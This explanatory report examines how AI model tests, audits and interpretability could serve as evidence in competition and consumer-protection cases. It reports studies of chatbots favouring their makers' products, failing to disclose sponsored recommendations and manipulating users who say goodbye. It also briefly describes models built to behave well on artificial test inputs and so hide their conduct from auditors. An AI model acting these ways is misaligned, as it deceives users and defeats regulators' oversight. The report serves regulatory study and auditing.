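# Interpretability and model evaluations as evidence in competition and consumer protection cases

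## What a regulator must prove and what can be learned from a model

Competition law bars powerful firms from shutting out rivals by means other than a better product. Consumer protection law bars firms from misleading or pressuring the people who buy from them. Authorities enforcing these laws must prove what a firm did, sometimes why it did it, and often what effect it had. More and more of this conduct involves AI models, and even the companies that build these models cannot fully explain how they arrive at a given output. It is therefore an open question how far a test of a model, or a study of its inner workings, can serve as proof.

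Suppose an online marketplace sells its own brand of batteries alongside other sellers' brands. A shopper asks the site's AI assistant which batteries to buy, and the assistant recommends the house brand. Rival sellers complain, and a regulator has to decide whether the recommendation is unlawful.

The batteries are invented, but the situation is close to real ones. In September 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces both competition and consumer law, sued Amazon. It claimed, among other things, that Amazon biases search results toward its own products over ones it knows to be better (Waldfogel, 2024). The case was still running in September 2026, according to *Amazon, Walmart shopping chatbots accused of suppressing ‘Made in USA’ products* (Sunil, 2026). In May 2026, Amazon began answering some queries in its search bar with suggestions from a language model, according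 to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). The new tool, Alexa for Shopping, appears by default, whereas its predecessor, Rufus, opened only when a shopper clicked an icon.

### What each law requires

The recommendation alone doesn't prove a violation, since the house brand may be the best and cheapest battery on the site. The law the regulator uses determines what else it needs to prove.

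Under section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute on monopolies, a regulator must prove that a firm has monopoly power in a relevant market and that it willfully acquired or kept that power. Growth through a superior product, business acumen or historic accident does not count. The Supreme Court set out this test in *Grinnell*. *The Morality of Monopolization Law* lists practices that courts have held to meet it, including refusals to deal, exclusionary contracts and below-cost pricing. A slanted recommendation does not obviously fit any of these, and Francis argues in *Making Sense of Monopolization* that lawyers remain unsure what the offence means.

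Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids a dominant firm from abusing its position. In September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice dismissed Google's last appeal against a €2.42 billion fine for favouring its own comparison-shopping service. The judgment made self-preferencing (a platform treating its own products better than rivals' equivalent ones) an abuse in its own right, but did not create a general duty of equal treatment. *Explaining self-preferencing* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the test that commentators draw from the judgment: market power, promotion of the firm's own service combined with demotion of rivals, significant foreclosure effects (rivals losing their route to customers), and specific circumstances that aggravate the harm. Cogent circumstantial evidence can be enough.

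The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) requires the regulator to prove less. Article 6(5) forbids a "gatekeeper" to rank its own products and services more favourably than similar ones from third parties, and the regulator does not have to prove any effect on the market. The law presumes that a firm is a gatekeeper if it passes certain thresholds, including 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for a core service such as a marketplace or search engine. "Ranking" covers the prominence that virtual assistants give to goods, even where they present a single result, so one spoken suggestion can count. Article 8(1) also requires the gatekeeper to demonstrate that it complies. The European Commission based its July decision against Google Search, *Case DMA.100193* (2026), on this ban. In the batteries example, most of the argument would be over whether the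 products are "similar".

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans both deceptive and unfair practices, with a different test for each. Under the FTC's policy statement (FTC, 1983), a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choice. The FTC does not have to prove that anyone was actually deceived. The FTC (2016) repeated this test in a statement on advertisements with a deceptive format, a problem that sponsored recommendations could easily raise.

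The 1983 statement has a special rule for opinions, under which a seller may be liable for one that it does not honestly hold or whose basis it misrepresents. The rule matters here because some chatbots phrase product advice as opinion. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) put real shopping questions to popular AI services in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*. ChatGPT expressed a first-person preference ("my pick") in 79% of its answers that recommended products, compared with 7% for Google's Gemini and 2% for the AI Overviews in Google Search. It is hard to say what it would mean for a chatbot to hold an opinion honestly, but easier to determine whether its answer misstates the basis for the recommendation.

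To prove that a practice is unfair, a regulator must show that it causes consumers substantial injury, that they could not reasonably have avoided the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The FTC (1980) noted that a small harm to many people can be substantial, which would include overcharging by a few cents on each of millions of packs of batteries.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers much of the same conduct. It prohibits conduct that falls short of professional diligence and distorts the average consumer's decisions, and separately prohibits misleading and aggressive practices. The UK inherited its rules from the directive. *Algorithms* (2021), a paper from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, describes them as also covering the omission of material information that a consumer needs to make an informed choice.

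### Four kinds of fact

Most of these elements are facts about what the system does, why it does it, what the firm told people, or what effect followed. Market power is an exception because it concerns the firm's position, not the assistant. The table shows how much a test of the assistant could help prove each element.

| What the regulator must show | Where it matters | Kind of fact | Can a test of the system reach it? |
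|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant favours the firm's products over similar rival products | DMA Article 6(5), Article 102 | What the system does | Yes, given comparable products |
| The assistant's answers make false claims or omit important facts | FTC deception, EU directive | What the system does, and what the firm told people | Yes |
| The firm's advertising makes a promise about the assistant | FTC deception, EU directive | What the firm told people | No, though a test may show that the promise is false |
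| The firm acted willfully, or knew what it was leaving out | Sherman Act section 2; a shortcut in FTC deception | Why | In part, and experts disagree how far |
| Reasonable consumers would be misled on a point that matters to them | FTC deception, EU directive | Effect (consumer understanding) | No |
| Rivals lost their route to customers, or consumers suffered injury | Section 2, Article 102, FTC unfairness | Effect (on the market and on consumers) | No |
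| Monopoly power, dominance or gatekeeper status | Section 2, Article 102, DMA | The firm's position | No |

The "why" row covers two questions: which part of the computation put the house brand on top, and whether anyone at the company wanted that result or knew of it and left it alone. The second question usually matters more in law, though its importance varies by rule. Article 6(5) does not require intent. In a deception case, the FTC presumes materiality if the seller knew, or should have known, that an ordinary consumer would need the missing information, so proof of knowledge helps the agency establish materiality. The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, notes that an AI system can arrive at an exclusionary strategy without human instruction. It suggests that authorities consider whether the firm could have foreseen or prevented the outcome.

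Amazon described its assistant Rufus as "a knowledgeable shopping expert right at your fingertips". A test can show whether Rufus deserves that description, but a survey or a judge's reading of the words is needed to determine whether shoppers take "expert" to mean "impartial".

Effects are even harder to infer from a model. *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026) reports research finding that consumers reject about six in ten of the products that AI shopping assistants suggest, so a biased suggestion may not lose a rival a sale. Amazon has said that customers who use Rufus on a shopping trip are over 60% more likely to buy something, but the figure does not show how much of that difference Rufus causes, because people who are about to buy are probably also the most likely to ask for help.

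An assistant can even pass every test of accuracy and still harm the market in a way that no examination of its answers would reveal. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models a market with three products of different quality, two of which a platform hosts. The assistant always shortlists the two products that are best for the shopper, and sellers set their prices knowing this. The seller of the middle-quality product may then give up on the shoppers who are willing to pay least, because winning them would require a lower price for everyone. If the platform hosts the high- and middle-quality products, both prices can be higher than without the assistant. This is a theoretical result, not a measurement of any real shop.

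### How an assistant arrives at a recommendation

A language model is a program that continues text. It uses the text so far to calculate a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. This randomness is one reason the same question can produce different product recommendations on different tries. The calculation depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. A preference for the house brand, if the model has one, is spread across many weights rather than stored in any single one.

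Developers set a model's weights by training it, first to predict a huge body of text well, and then with example answers or rewards for good ones. General-purpose models lack built-in knowledge of brands, product categories and how people shop, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, so developers often tune them again for retail. One such system, LLaSA, was trained on 65,000 shopping examples. If the examples favor the company's own brand, or the rewards track profit, the model can learn the same bias. It can also learn to favor a famous brand from ordinary web pages, without anyone at the company intending it.

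The system prompt is a set of written instructions that the company places before the shopper's message and that the shopper normally can't see. Adding a line such as "mention our own brand first" would immediately change the answers without changing the model's weights, and an engineer could delete the line just as quickly.

The model's weights do not hold today's prices and stock, so a separate retrieval system searches the catalogue and adds the products it finds to the model's input. If the search leaves out a rival's battery, the model is unlikely to recommend it, even if the model itself is unbiased.

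Ranking determines the order of the retrieved products. The ranking score may combine relevance, price and delivery time, and may also include advertising fees or the platform's profit margin.

A platform can also steer shoppers without biasing its ranking. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) points out that its assistant can ask about the one feature on which the favoured product excels. Even if the shopper answers truthfully and the ranking follows that answer, the shopper may end up with a product that is worse on something they care about more but never got to mention. The assistant's wording can also influence the choice, because the model that answers the shopper's question also chooses which products to highlight and how to describe them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) argues that this removes the old boundary between advice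 and selling.

So the same battery recommendation could come from any of several parts of the system, most of which an outsider cannot see. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that chatbot answers involve a model, web search and other components that the providers do not fully document. If the bias came from the catalogue search, even a perfect account of the model's weights would not reveal it.

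This difficulty was central to a dispute in the summer of 2026. *Made in America, Hidden by AI* (Meyer and Harris, 2026), by two researchers at Columbia Law School, reported that Amazon's assistant blocked questions about products "Made in USA" but allowed equivalent questions about products made in China. In the queries Baratta (2026) describes, a request containing "Made in the USA" returned the answer that Alexa had no access to the information, while a request with "in USA" instead returned American-made products. When the researchers asked why there was no filter for American goods, Alexa's answer was that one would "redirect significant sales away from their largest seller base". *Amazon, Walmart chatbots attract senator ire over ‘made in USA’ label snags* (Singh, 2026) reported in September that two US senators had quoted that line in a letter urging the FTC to investigate. Amazon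 called the suggestion that it deliberately withholds the information "fundamentally wrong" and said that it directs such questions to the product pages for accuracy.

The unequal treatment is much stronger evidence than Alexa's explanation of it, because it is observable behaviour that others could check by running the same queries. A rule or filter looks likelier than missing data as the cause, since a small change of wording made the products available. Alexa generates a statement about Amazon's motives in the same way as any other text, by producing a plausible continuation, and nothing published shows that it had any record of the company's reasons to draw on. If it did have such a record, for example in its system prompt, the record itself would be the evidence to put before a court.

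### Evaluation, audit and interpretability

A *behavioural evaluation* gives a model chosen inputs and measures its outputs. Its most precise form is the paired test, in which two inputs differ in only one feature. In the battery case, the tester would show the assistant two listings with the same price, reviews and delivery time, one from the platform and one from a rival, then swap the brand names and check whether the assistant still recommends the same brand.

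Outsiders can rarely do this on a live marketplace because they do not control the listings, so they have to compare products that happen to resemble each other. *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* made this comparison for ordinary search results, using data from volunteers who installed a browser extension that recorded what they saw. It found that Amazon's brands ranked above "observably similar" products. Amazon can still answer that its ranking reflects quality that the researchers could not measure. An unfiltered set of options is generally not a useful benchmark either, as Franck and Peitz (2026) point out in *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power*, because selecting and ordering options is part of the service.

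An *algorithmic audit* is a structured examination of an automated system against a stated standard. It may include behavioural evaluations, reviews of code and logs, and interviews with engineers. Some auditors have only outside access, which lets them query the system and see its outputs. Others have inside access to weights, code, training data, logs or design documents. The CMA said in 2021 that outside methods can identify potentially problematic systems, but that regulators need proper means of auditing a system to understand fully how it works and whether it breaks the law.

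*Interpretability* is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. A researcher might record the numbers that pass through the model as it answers, look for a pattern that appears whenever the house brand does, and then suppress that pattern to see whether the recommendation changes. This requires the deepest level of access to the model's internals. Whether a court would admit such a finding, and how convincing it would have to be, depends on rules that differ between countries and types of case.

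### Three views of how to prove a case

Supporters of external testing argue that the law is mostly about conduct, and that a regulator can prove conduct by querying the system as consumers do and measuring the answers. Such tests need little cooperation from the firm, and the other side can repeat them.

People who favour examining a model's internals reply that external tests cover only the situations the tester thought of, and that a regulator cannot use them to distinguish a hidden preference from an innocent cause. They think a regulator needs the weights, prompts, code and logs, as well as interpretability methods to understand the model itself.

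A third group would build cases mainly on company documents, sales and price data, and legal duties that require the firm to show it complies. They treat evidence from the model as supporting evidence, because market power, harm and human intent cannot be found in the model itself.

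## The case for testing a system from outside

Rules such as Article 6(5) of the Digital Markets Act and the FTC's ban on deception govern conduct, and the conduct in dispute is often the assistant's answers. A regulator who records enough of those answers has direct evidence and does not have to infer the breach from a design document or a pattern inside the model.

The answers also reflect the combined effect of the model, its instructions, the catalogue search and the ranking, so a tester can detect a bias without knowing which part caused it. The tester does not need the firm's permission to do this.

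### Swapping the label

The cleanest test of self-preferencing is a paired test, in which the assistant chooses between two battery listings that are identical except for the brand name. A tester who cannot change the listings on the live site can write both, paste them into a fresh conversation, and then ask again with the names swapped. The tester should also swap the order of the listings, in case the assistant tends to pick whichever comes first. If the brand name makes no difference, the assistant should pick each brand about half the time.

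Suppose the house brand wins 580 of 1,000 trials, or 58%. The standard error is √(0.58 × 0.42 / 1,000), about 1.6 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 55% to 61%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95 times in 100. Since 50% lies well outside this one, chance is a poor explanation for the result.

This calculation is valid only if the 1,000 trials are independent, which they rarely are. Testers usually write a limited number of question templates and run each one many times, and answers to the same template tend to be similar. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intra-cluster correlation, which normally runs from 0 (no more alike than answers to different templates) to 1 (identical). Suppose the tester ran 50 templates 20 times each, and the correlation was 0.1. The design effect, the factor by which this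 clustering inflates the variance, is 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9. Dividing 1,000 by 2.9 gives an effective sample of about 345, and the interval widens to about 53% to 63%.

| Design, with 580 wins in 1,000 trials | Intra-cluster correlation | Design effect | Effective sample | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 templates, once each | none | 1 | 1,000 | 55% to 61% |
| 200 templates, 5 times each | 0.1 | 1.4 | 714 | 54% to 62% |
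| 50 templates, 20 times each | 0.1 | 2.9 | 345 | 53% to 63% |
| 50 templates, 20 times each | 0.3 | 6.7 | 149 | 50% to 66% |

In the last row the lower end is barely above 50%, so a firm's expert would have good reason to argue about the correlation. Running the same 50 templates more often would help little, because at a correlation of 0.1 their effective sample can never exceed 500. Writing new templates helps much more.

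A result of 53% to 63% shows that the house brand's name changed the assistant's choice, because nothing else differed between the listings, but it doesn't show why. The brand may be well known, and strong brand preferences are common in chatbots. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found that Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek named their top-ranked brand in 71%, 76% and 70% of responses, averaged across categories. A tester can check this by adding a famous brand that the platform does not own. If that brand gains as much from the swap as the house brand does, fame is a better explanation than ownership.

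The test also bypasses the catalogue search and ranking, because the tester supplied the listings. It measures bias only between identical products, where even a slight preference can decide the choice. To find out how much the label is worth, the tester could cut the rival's price step by step until the system chooses the two brands equally often. None of this would prove what the company knew or what effect the bias had.

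### Do chatbots favour their makers?

In *DarkBench*, an early attempt to measure such bias, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote 660 prompts to provoke six kinds of undesirable behaviour. One was brand bias, which they defined as making the chatbot's own company, model or product seem better. They gave each prompt once to each of 14 models and had three of those models judge the 9,240 answers. On average, the judges found brand bias in 29% of the answers to the brand-bias prompts, ranging from 1% for Mistral 7B to 64% for GPT-4.

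These figures are hard to use as proof of favouritism. The Gemini judge rated brand bias in Gemini models more leniently than the other two judges did. The prompts also lacked a paired control, and GPT-4 was one of the best chatbots of its time, so some of what looked like bias in its answers may have been accurate. Kran and colleagues conclude that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their makers' products, but this cannot be established from the models' answers alone.

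Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, tested whether models that write software favour the cloud services of their own maker or its close partner. They gave 13 models 20 programming scenarios in which several providers offered comparable services. Ten of the models had a tie to one of the providers. The other three, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, had none, so their choices served as a baseline. Six of the ten chose their affiliated provider significantly more often than the baseline, by up to 18.8 percentage points.

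The excess reached 39.2 points when the models worked as agents, building ten-file programs over several steps. Early choices also tended to persist. In the strongest case, after a model had picked its affiliated provider for the first file, the choice persisted at a rate of 90.3% in later files that did not depend on it. This matters to a competition authority because a developer who accepts the code may find it expensive to switch providers later. Catal and colleagues also accounted for clustering by keeping all five answers to the same prompt together when they calculated uncertainty. Their baseline does not isolate the cause, though, since a Google model may simply have seen more of Google's documentation in training.

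In *Corporate Loyalty*, a preregistered study, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative stories about those companies, using 25 prompt templates. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own maker's controversies more favorably than other companies'. If there were no real difference, one this large would appear less than once in 100,000 times. The study found no such evidence for Alibaba, Meta or Google. An opposing expert would probably point out that a Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had helped select most of the stories.

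The bias is modest. xAI's models scored 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean always favourable to their maker and always unfavourable to everyone else. Finke and Casper note that nobody would detect it in normal use. This is a good argument for large outside tests, because the bias only appears across thousands of answers. The finding could also matter in a deception case, because it is hard to reconcile with what some of these companies promise. xAI advertises Grok as "truth-seeking", and OpenAI's published rules for its models forbid steering users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". Finke and Casper leave open whether the companies intended the bias, caused it by accident, or made no choice that led to it.

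*Value Leakage* (2026) comes closer to a pure label swap. It attached different AI companies' names to the same post and asked models how likely it was that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability about 3.2% higher when the name was Anthropic, its maker, while Gemini showed a bias against Google. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found a much stronger pattern in word-association tasks, where models overwhelmingly paired positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives. But shoppers don't use models for word association, and neither result shows that the same models would recommend a worse product.

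### Adding a sponsor

Advertising gives a chatbot's operator another reason to tilt its answers. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, set up 23 models as flight-booking assistants and suggested in the system prompt that they favour certain airlines. The assistant had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. The researchers picked the sponsors at random for each trial, so an airline's reputation could not explain the result.

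Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, models recommended it to 64% of customers whose requests suggested they were well off and 49% of those whose requests suggested they were poor. A tester who used only one generic customer would have missed that difference. In another experiment, GPT-5.1 failed to disclose the sponsorship 89% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 98%. Wu and colleagues say this could break rules on deceptive practices if a company deployed such a system.

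The researchers wrote the instruction themselves, so the study shows how models behave when an operator asks them to favour a sponsor, but not whether any travel site has done so. To prove that one has, a regulator would have to test the live assistant or obtain its system prompt.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reproduced four experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models. It found that a user request of about thirty tokens removed the effect in every one, except when the sponsored products were harmful. A company could use this result in its defence, because the FTC's unfairness test covers only injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided. The obvious reply is that few shoppers know they need to make such a request.

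### Scripting a conversation

To test for manipulation, the tester scripts a conversation up to a point where pressuring the user would benefit the company, such as when a shopper says they want to think it over, and records the system's reply. Human raters then score the reply against written definitions of tactics such as guilt or false urgency. For some tactics the tester also has to check the facts, because "only two left" is false urgency only if the shop has more.

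The best-known test of this kind concerns companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, collected 200 replies to farewells from each of six widely used apps. The language model GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a randomly chosen goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers sorted the replies into six tactics, with high agreement for every app. The tactics included suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, claiming to be hurt, hinting at something to stay for, and acting as if the user needed permission to go.

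| App | Replies that used a manipulative tactic |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4%. De Freitas and colleagues included Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, as a contrast because they expected it to behave better. A single app is weak evidence that a firm's aims shape its chatbot's behaviour, but it undercuts a defence that such replies are unavoidable.

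The 37.4% is a share of goodbyes, and many users leave without saying one. The same researchers examined three other sets of chatbot conversations, in which between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell. If those rates held for the five apps, a manipulative goodbye would appear in very roughly 4% to 9% of conversations. That is still a lot for an app with millions of users, but a regulator who quoted 37% as the share of conversations would be wrong.

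De Freitas and colleagues then measured how the tactics affect people, which tests of the apps alone could not show. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion built for the study, said goodbye, and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. Those who got the neutral reply sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. Those who were told "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent an average of 3.6 and stayed for 98 seconds. Curiosity explained much of that increase, but enjoyment did not. Anger played a part across the tactics. In a sample of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, 75% of participants repeated that they wanted to leave.

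This combination of an audit of the real apps and a randomised experiment on people is probably the strongest evidence of manipulation a regulator could get without the firm's help. But the participants were paid to talk to a chatbot they had just met, and a lawyer would still have to explain why an extra minute and a half of chat amounts to substantial injury.

The same approach works for shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, the researchers marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored and scored the assistant's description of each book separately. Because the choice was random, any consistent difference between the descriptions of sponsored and unsponsored books had to come from the sponsorship. Raters agreed well on most tactics. They agreed least on "understated description", which required judging whether the assistant had made less effort for a book,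 so a firm's expert would probably attack that category first.

### Timing the service that rivals get

A company can also use a model to exclude rivals without giving anyone bad advice. Many firms build products on a model they rent from a provider such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. They connect to it through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The provider often sells competing products. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026) argues that a provider could hold back these rivals without changing its prices, by serving them more slowly, refusing more of their requests, withholding features or routing users to its own tools.

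Besanson and Celani propose comparing the service that the provider's own product receives with what similar outside customers receive in the same region, under the same load and on the same contract tier. The auditor would record response times, errors and refused requests. Averages can hide a problem, so the measures include the 95th and 99th percentiles of response time, which only the slowest 5% and 1% of requests exceed. They would flag a gap of more than 15% in these percentiles or in refusals if it lasts over a rolling seven-day window and the provider has not documented objective reasons for it. The 15% threshold is a practical suggestion and has no legal standing. For routing, the auditor would check whether the assistant picks the provider's own tools more often than their quality justifies, which requires an independent measure of quality.

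In a second paper with the same main title, Besanson (2026) works out when a provider would profit from giving rivals worse service. In this model it does so when

α × m × S × (1 − S + s) > p × ρ × η / q

The left side reflects the profit from customers whom the provider's app wins over, where α is the share of an app's quality that depends on the model, m is the provider's profit margin on its own app, and S and s are the market shares of that app and of a typical rival. The right side reflects the API fees that the provider loses when rivals stay out of the market, where p is the price of API access, ρ is the chance that a rival enters, η is how strongly that chance responds to the quality of service, and q is the quality that rivals get. In Besanson's illustrative figures, Google has the strongest incentive to discriminate, and Anthropic has almost none in its consumer business. These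 figures help a regulator decide where to look, but they are not evidence of conduct, and as of April 2026 no public data systematically measured the actual gaps.

An audit would have to deal with several innocent explanations. The provider's own product may run closer to the servers or reuse stored results, and it usually adds its own instructions and search tools, so the same request can involve somewhat different work. Besanson recommends removing some of these differences but keeping those that might themselves be discriminatory, such as privileged access to tools. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, developers complained that Opus 4.6 had got worse, and some guessed that the company had moved computing power to other projects. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson points out that capacity limits or changing workloads could produce the same pattern, and argues that only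 repeated matched measurements could separate the explanations. Even those measurements would be better evidence that rivals got worse service than that anyone intended it.

### Working from past outputs

When a regulator has only a record of what a system did and cannot send it new queries in a controlled way, a common workaround is to train a second model, a mimic, to imitate the system and then study the mimic. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, show the weakness of this approach using Amazon listings that the news organisation The Markup had collected for a 2021 investigation. They trained five mimics that predicted Amazon's product rankings about equally well, with accuracies between 69% and 72%. Standard explanation methods gave different accounts of what drove the rankings depending on which mimic was used, so a firm could pick the account that made it look best.

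Their alternative fits a simple scoring model directly to the recorded outputs. The model gives each feature of a product, such as its reviews, brand or seller, a score, and adds the scores to predict how the system treated the product. During fitting, the computer repeatedly hides a random selection of features and adjusts the scores so that the remaining features predict the outcome as well as possible. A feature's final score shows how much a prediction should change once that feature is known.

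On the Amazon data, the most important feature was whether the product was an Amazon brand, as The Markup's mimic had also suggested. Unlike the mimics, the new method also showed that it mattered whether Amazon was the seller. Rawal and colleagues see this as a possible sign that Amazon favours other companies' goods when it sells them itself.

Rawal and colleagues' method makes no causal assumptions, so it can show that Amazon's role as seller predicts the ranking but not that it causes it. If goods sold by Amazon also arrive faster and the data leave out delivery times, the ranking may depend on speed rather than on the seller. They argue that the Digital Markets Act does not strictly require proof of a causal link. That may be right, but Article 6(5) still requires the products to be similar, and a missing feature such as delivery speed is directly relevant to whether they are. So although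 a firm could no longer dispute the choice of mimic, it could still dispute the choice of features.

The method has one clear advantage over tests that use artificial inputs, because someone can build a system that behaves well whenever an input looks artificial, and so hide what it does to real people. Rawal and colleagues ran ten experiments on models built to deceive explanation methods in this way. Their method identified the feature that the model really relied on, such as race or gender, more than 89% of the time in every experiment. Two standard methods, SHAP and LIME, exceeded 5% only once.

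### Whose questions?

A firm facing such tests will often reply that real customers don't ask those questions. This is a good reply to DarkBench, because Kran and colleagues wrote their prompts to provoke bad behaviour. Wording can also matter a great deal. In *Value Leakage*, Claude Opus 4.6 showed a much smaller bias towards Anthropic than its successor did, and almost all of the older model's bias came from one of three versions of the question.

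Testers can avoid much of this problem by using questions that people really asked. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues took 2,528 requests for buying advice from two public collections of chatbot conversations. They chose 117 about physical products and submitted each three times, with the original spelling, to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search. The collections contain too many people interested in technology to represent all shoppers, but the researchers did not invent the questions. Testers can also register their plan in advance, as Finke and Casper did, which makes it harder to report only the prompts that produced the desired answer.

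Results also depend on whether the tester uses a chatbot's website or its API. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent the same questions to the public websites and the APIs moments apart. On average, ChatGPT's website and API shared only 12.0% of their displayed source domains, and Gemini's shared 14.8%. Finke and Casper accessed their models through an API service, so their results are weaker evidence about the apps that consumers use. The problem is smaller for Catal and colleagues, because programmers often use models through an API.

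How representative the questions need to be depends on what the regulator wants to prove. A few hundred invented questions may be enough to show that an assistant favours the house brand when all else is equal. To estimate how often shoppers get a biased answer, the regulator needs a representative sample of shoppers' real questions, which usually only the firm has. A firm that calls the test unrepresentative can rerun it on queries from its own logs and disclose the results. If the firm is a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act, it must already be able to demonstrate its compliance.

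## The case for looking inside the system

Suppose a regulator uses an outside test to prove that the assistant picks the house brand more often than an identical rival. The company will probably reply that its batteries are popular and that the model learned this from the web. Adding a famous outside brand to the test can strengthen or weaken this reply, but it doesn't show where the preference came from.

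For people who want regulators to look inside the system, the main question is what caused its behavior. The cause determines whether the company has an innocent explanation, who is responsible and which remedy would work. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that standard evaluations detect failures but cannot explain their origins.

### One recommendation, four possible causes

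The preference could come from web pages in the training data, the system prompt, a training reward or the catalogue search, and who is responsible and what remedy is needed depend on which it was. If the model learned the preference from the web, the company may not have wanted it, and a company that rents its model from a developer would not have chosen the web pages either. The remedy would be to train the preference out or counteract it.

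A line in the system prompt that favours the house brand would be very hard to explain away, though easy to delete.

If the company rewarded the model for high-margin sales, it is responsible for that choice even though nobody mentioned the brand, and it would have to retrain the model.

If the search misses rivals' batteries because their index entries are incomplete, the gaps could be accidental or deliberate. Either way, the company has to repair the index, and retraining the model would not help.

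Each cause leaves its traces in a different place, and an investigator needs the matching form of access to find them.

| Access to | What it could reveal about the batteries | What could stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | The assistant favours the house brand under stated conditions | Which component is responsible |
| Logs | Which products the search passed to the model in real conversations | Why the search chose them |
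| System prompts and configuration | An instruction to favour the house brand and, if the company keeps old versions, who added it and when | Preferences that the model learned in training |
| Ranking code | Whether the score includes profit margin, advertising fees or ownership | How any learned part of the score works |
| Training data and reward design | Whether the examples or rewards favoured the house brand | Whether the model learned its preference from them |
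| Weights and activations (the numbers a model computes as it answers) | Whether the model itself carries the preference, and which internal signals drive it | What anyone at the company intended |

Inside access also lets an investigator change one component at a time, without having to interpret the model's activations. She could take a question from the logs and check whether the rival's battery reached the model. If it did, she could delete the suspicious line from the system prompt and ask again, repeating each version many times because the answers vary. If the model still tends to recommend the house brand, she could swap in the version from before the company tuned it for retail. If the preference then disappears, the tuning probably caused it, and she can examine the training examples and rewards.

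*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) works through a hypothetical case in which a financial firm's assistant, which runs on another company's model, starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider has the weights and training data, and traces the behaviour with high confidence to corrupted training examples. The financial firm has the logs, prompts and retrieval store, and can show that a suspicious entry in the store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, which supports a medium-confidence finding. A regulator who sees only outputs can prove the harmful pattern, but cannot tell whether the cause lies in the model or in what the firm supplied to it.

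These grades are the researchers' judgement about a hypothetical case, and nobody has yet tested their framework on a body of real investigations. The grades also concern the cause of the system's behaviour, while a regulator enforcing Article 6(5) of the Digital Markets Act may need to show only its pattern.

A regulator should first secure the records that disappear soonest. The full text that reached the model, including the products returned by the search, is usually lost once the request ends unless someone logs it. Weights and training data last much longer, but they normally stay with the developer. The evidence that best explains a harm is therefore often the hardest for the injured party to obtain.

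### Why regulators ask for more than queries

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reached a similar view in 2021. It saw value in outside tests, but pointed out that an algorithm's inputs often include things a tester cannot observe, such as a shopper's past behaviour, device and location. Some outputs are invisible too, because a company can sort its customers into groups without telling them.

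With access, the CMA would start with the company's documents, which may state the business objective, the quantity that training maximised and the measures managers used to judge the system. It would then look at the system's inputs and outputs. The CMA thinks that some audits may not need the code, because data from live use or from the company's own experiments on its users may be enough.

The paper describes reading code as less promising. Reviewing complex software by hand is extremely difficult, and malicious code has survived in open-source programs that anyone can inspect. Running the code on chosen inputs is generally more informative. For many systems, the most effective audit may be a randomised trial on the whole service. Web companies already run many such trials for their own purposes.

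The company holds nearly all of this material. The CMA therefore concluded that a full audit depends heavily on the company's cooperation, and that regulators need formal powers to gather information as well as incentives for companies to engage.

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), in which the CMA works with the UK's data protection, financial and communications regulators, came to much the same conclusion a year later. The DRCF's *Auditing algorithms* (2022) describes three types of audit. A governance audit checks whether a company followed proper policies, an empirical audit measures inputs and outputs, and a technical audit examines the data, code and methods. An empirical audit can find a problem but generally does not show why it exists or how to fix it, so the DRCF suggests it as a first step before a technical audit. People in the field told the DRCF that companies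 were reluctant to cooperate and that auditors risked legal sanctions for scraping websites. Some regulators are better placed because they can demand data and code during an investigation.

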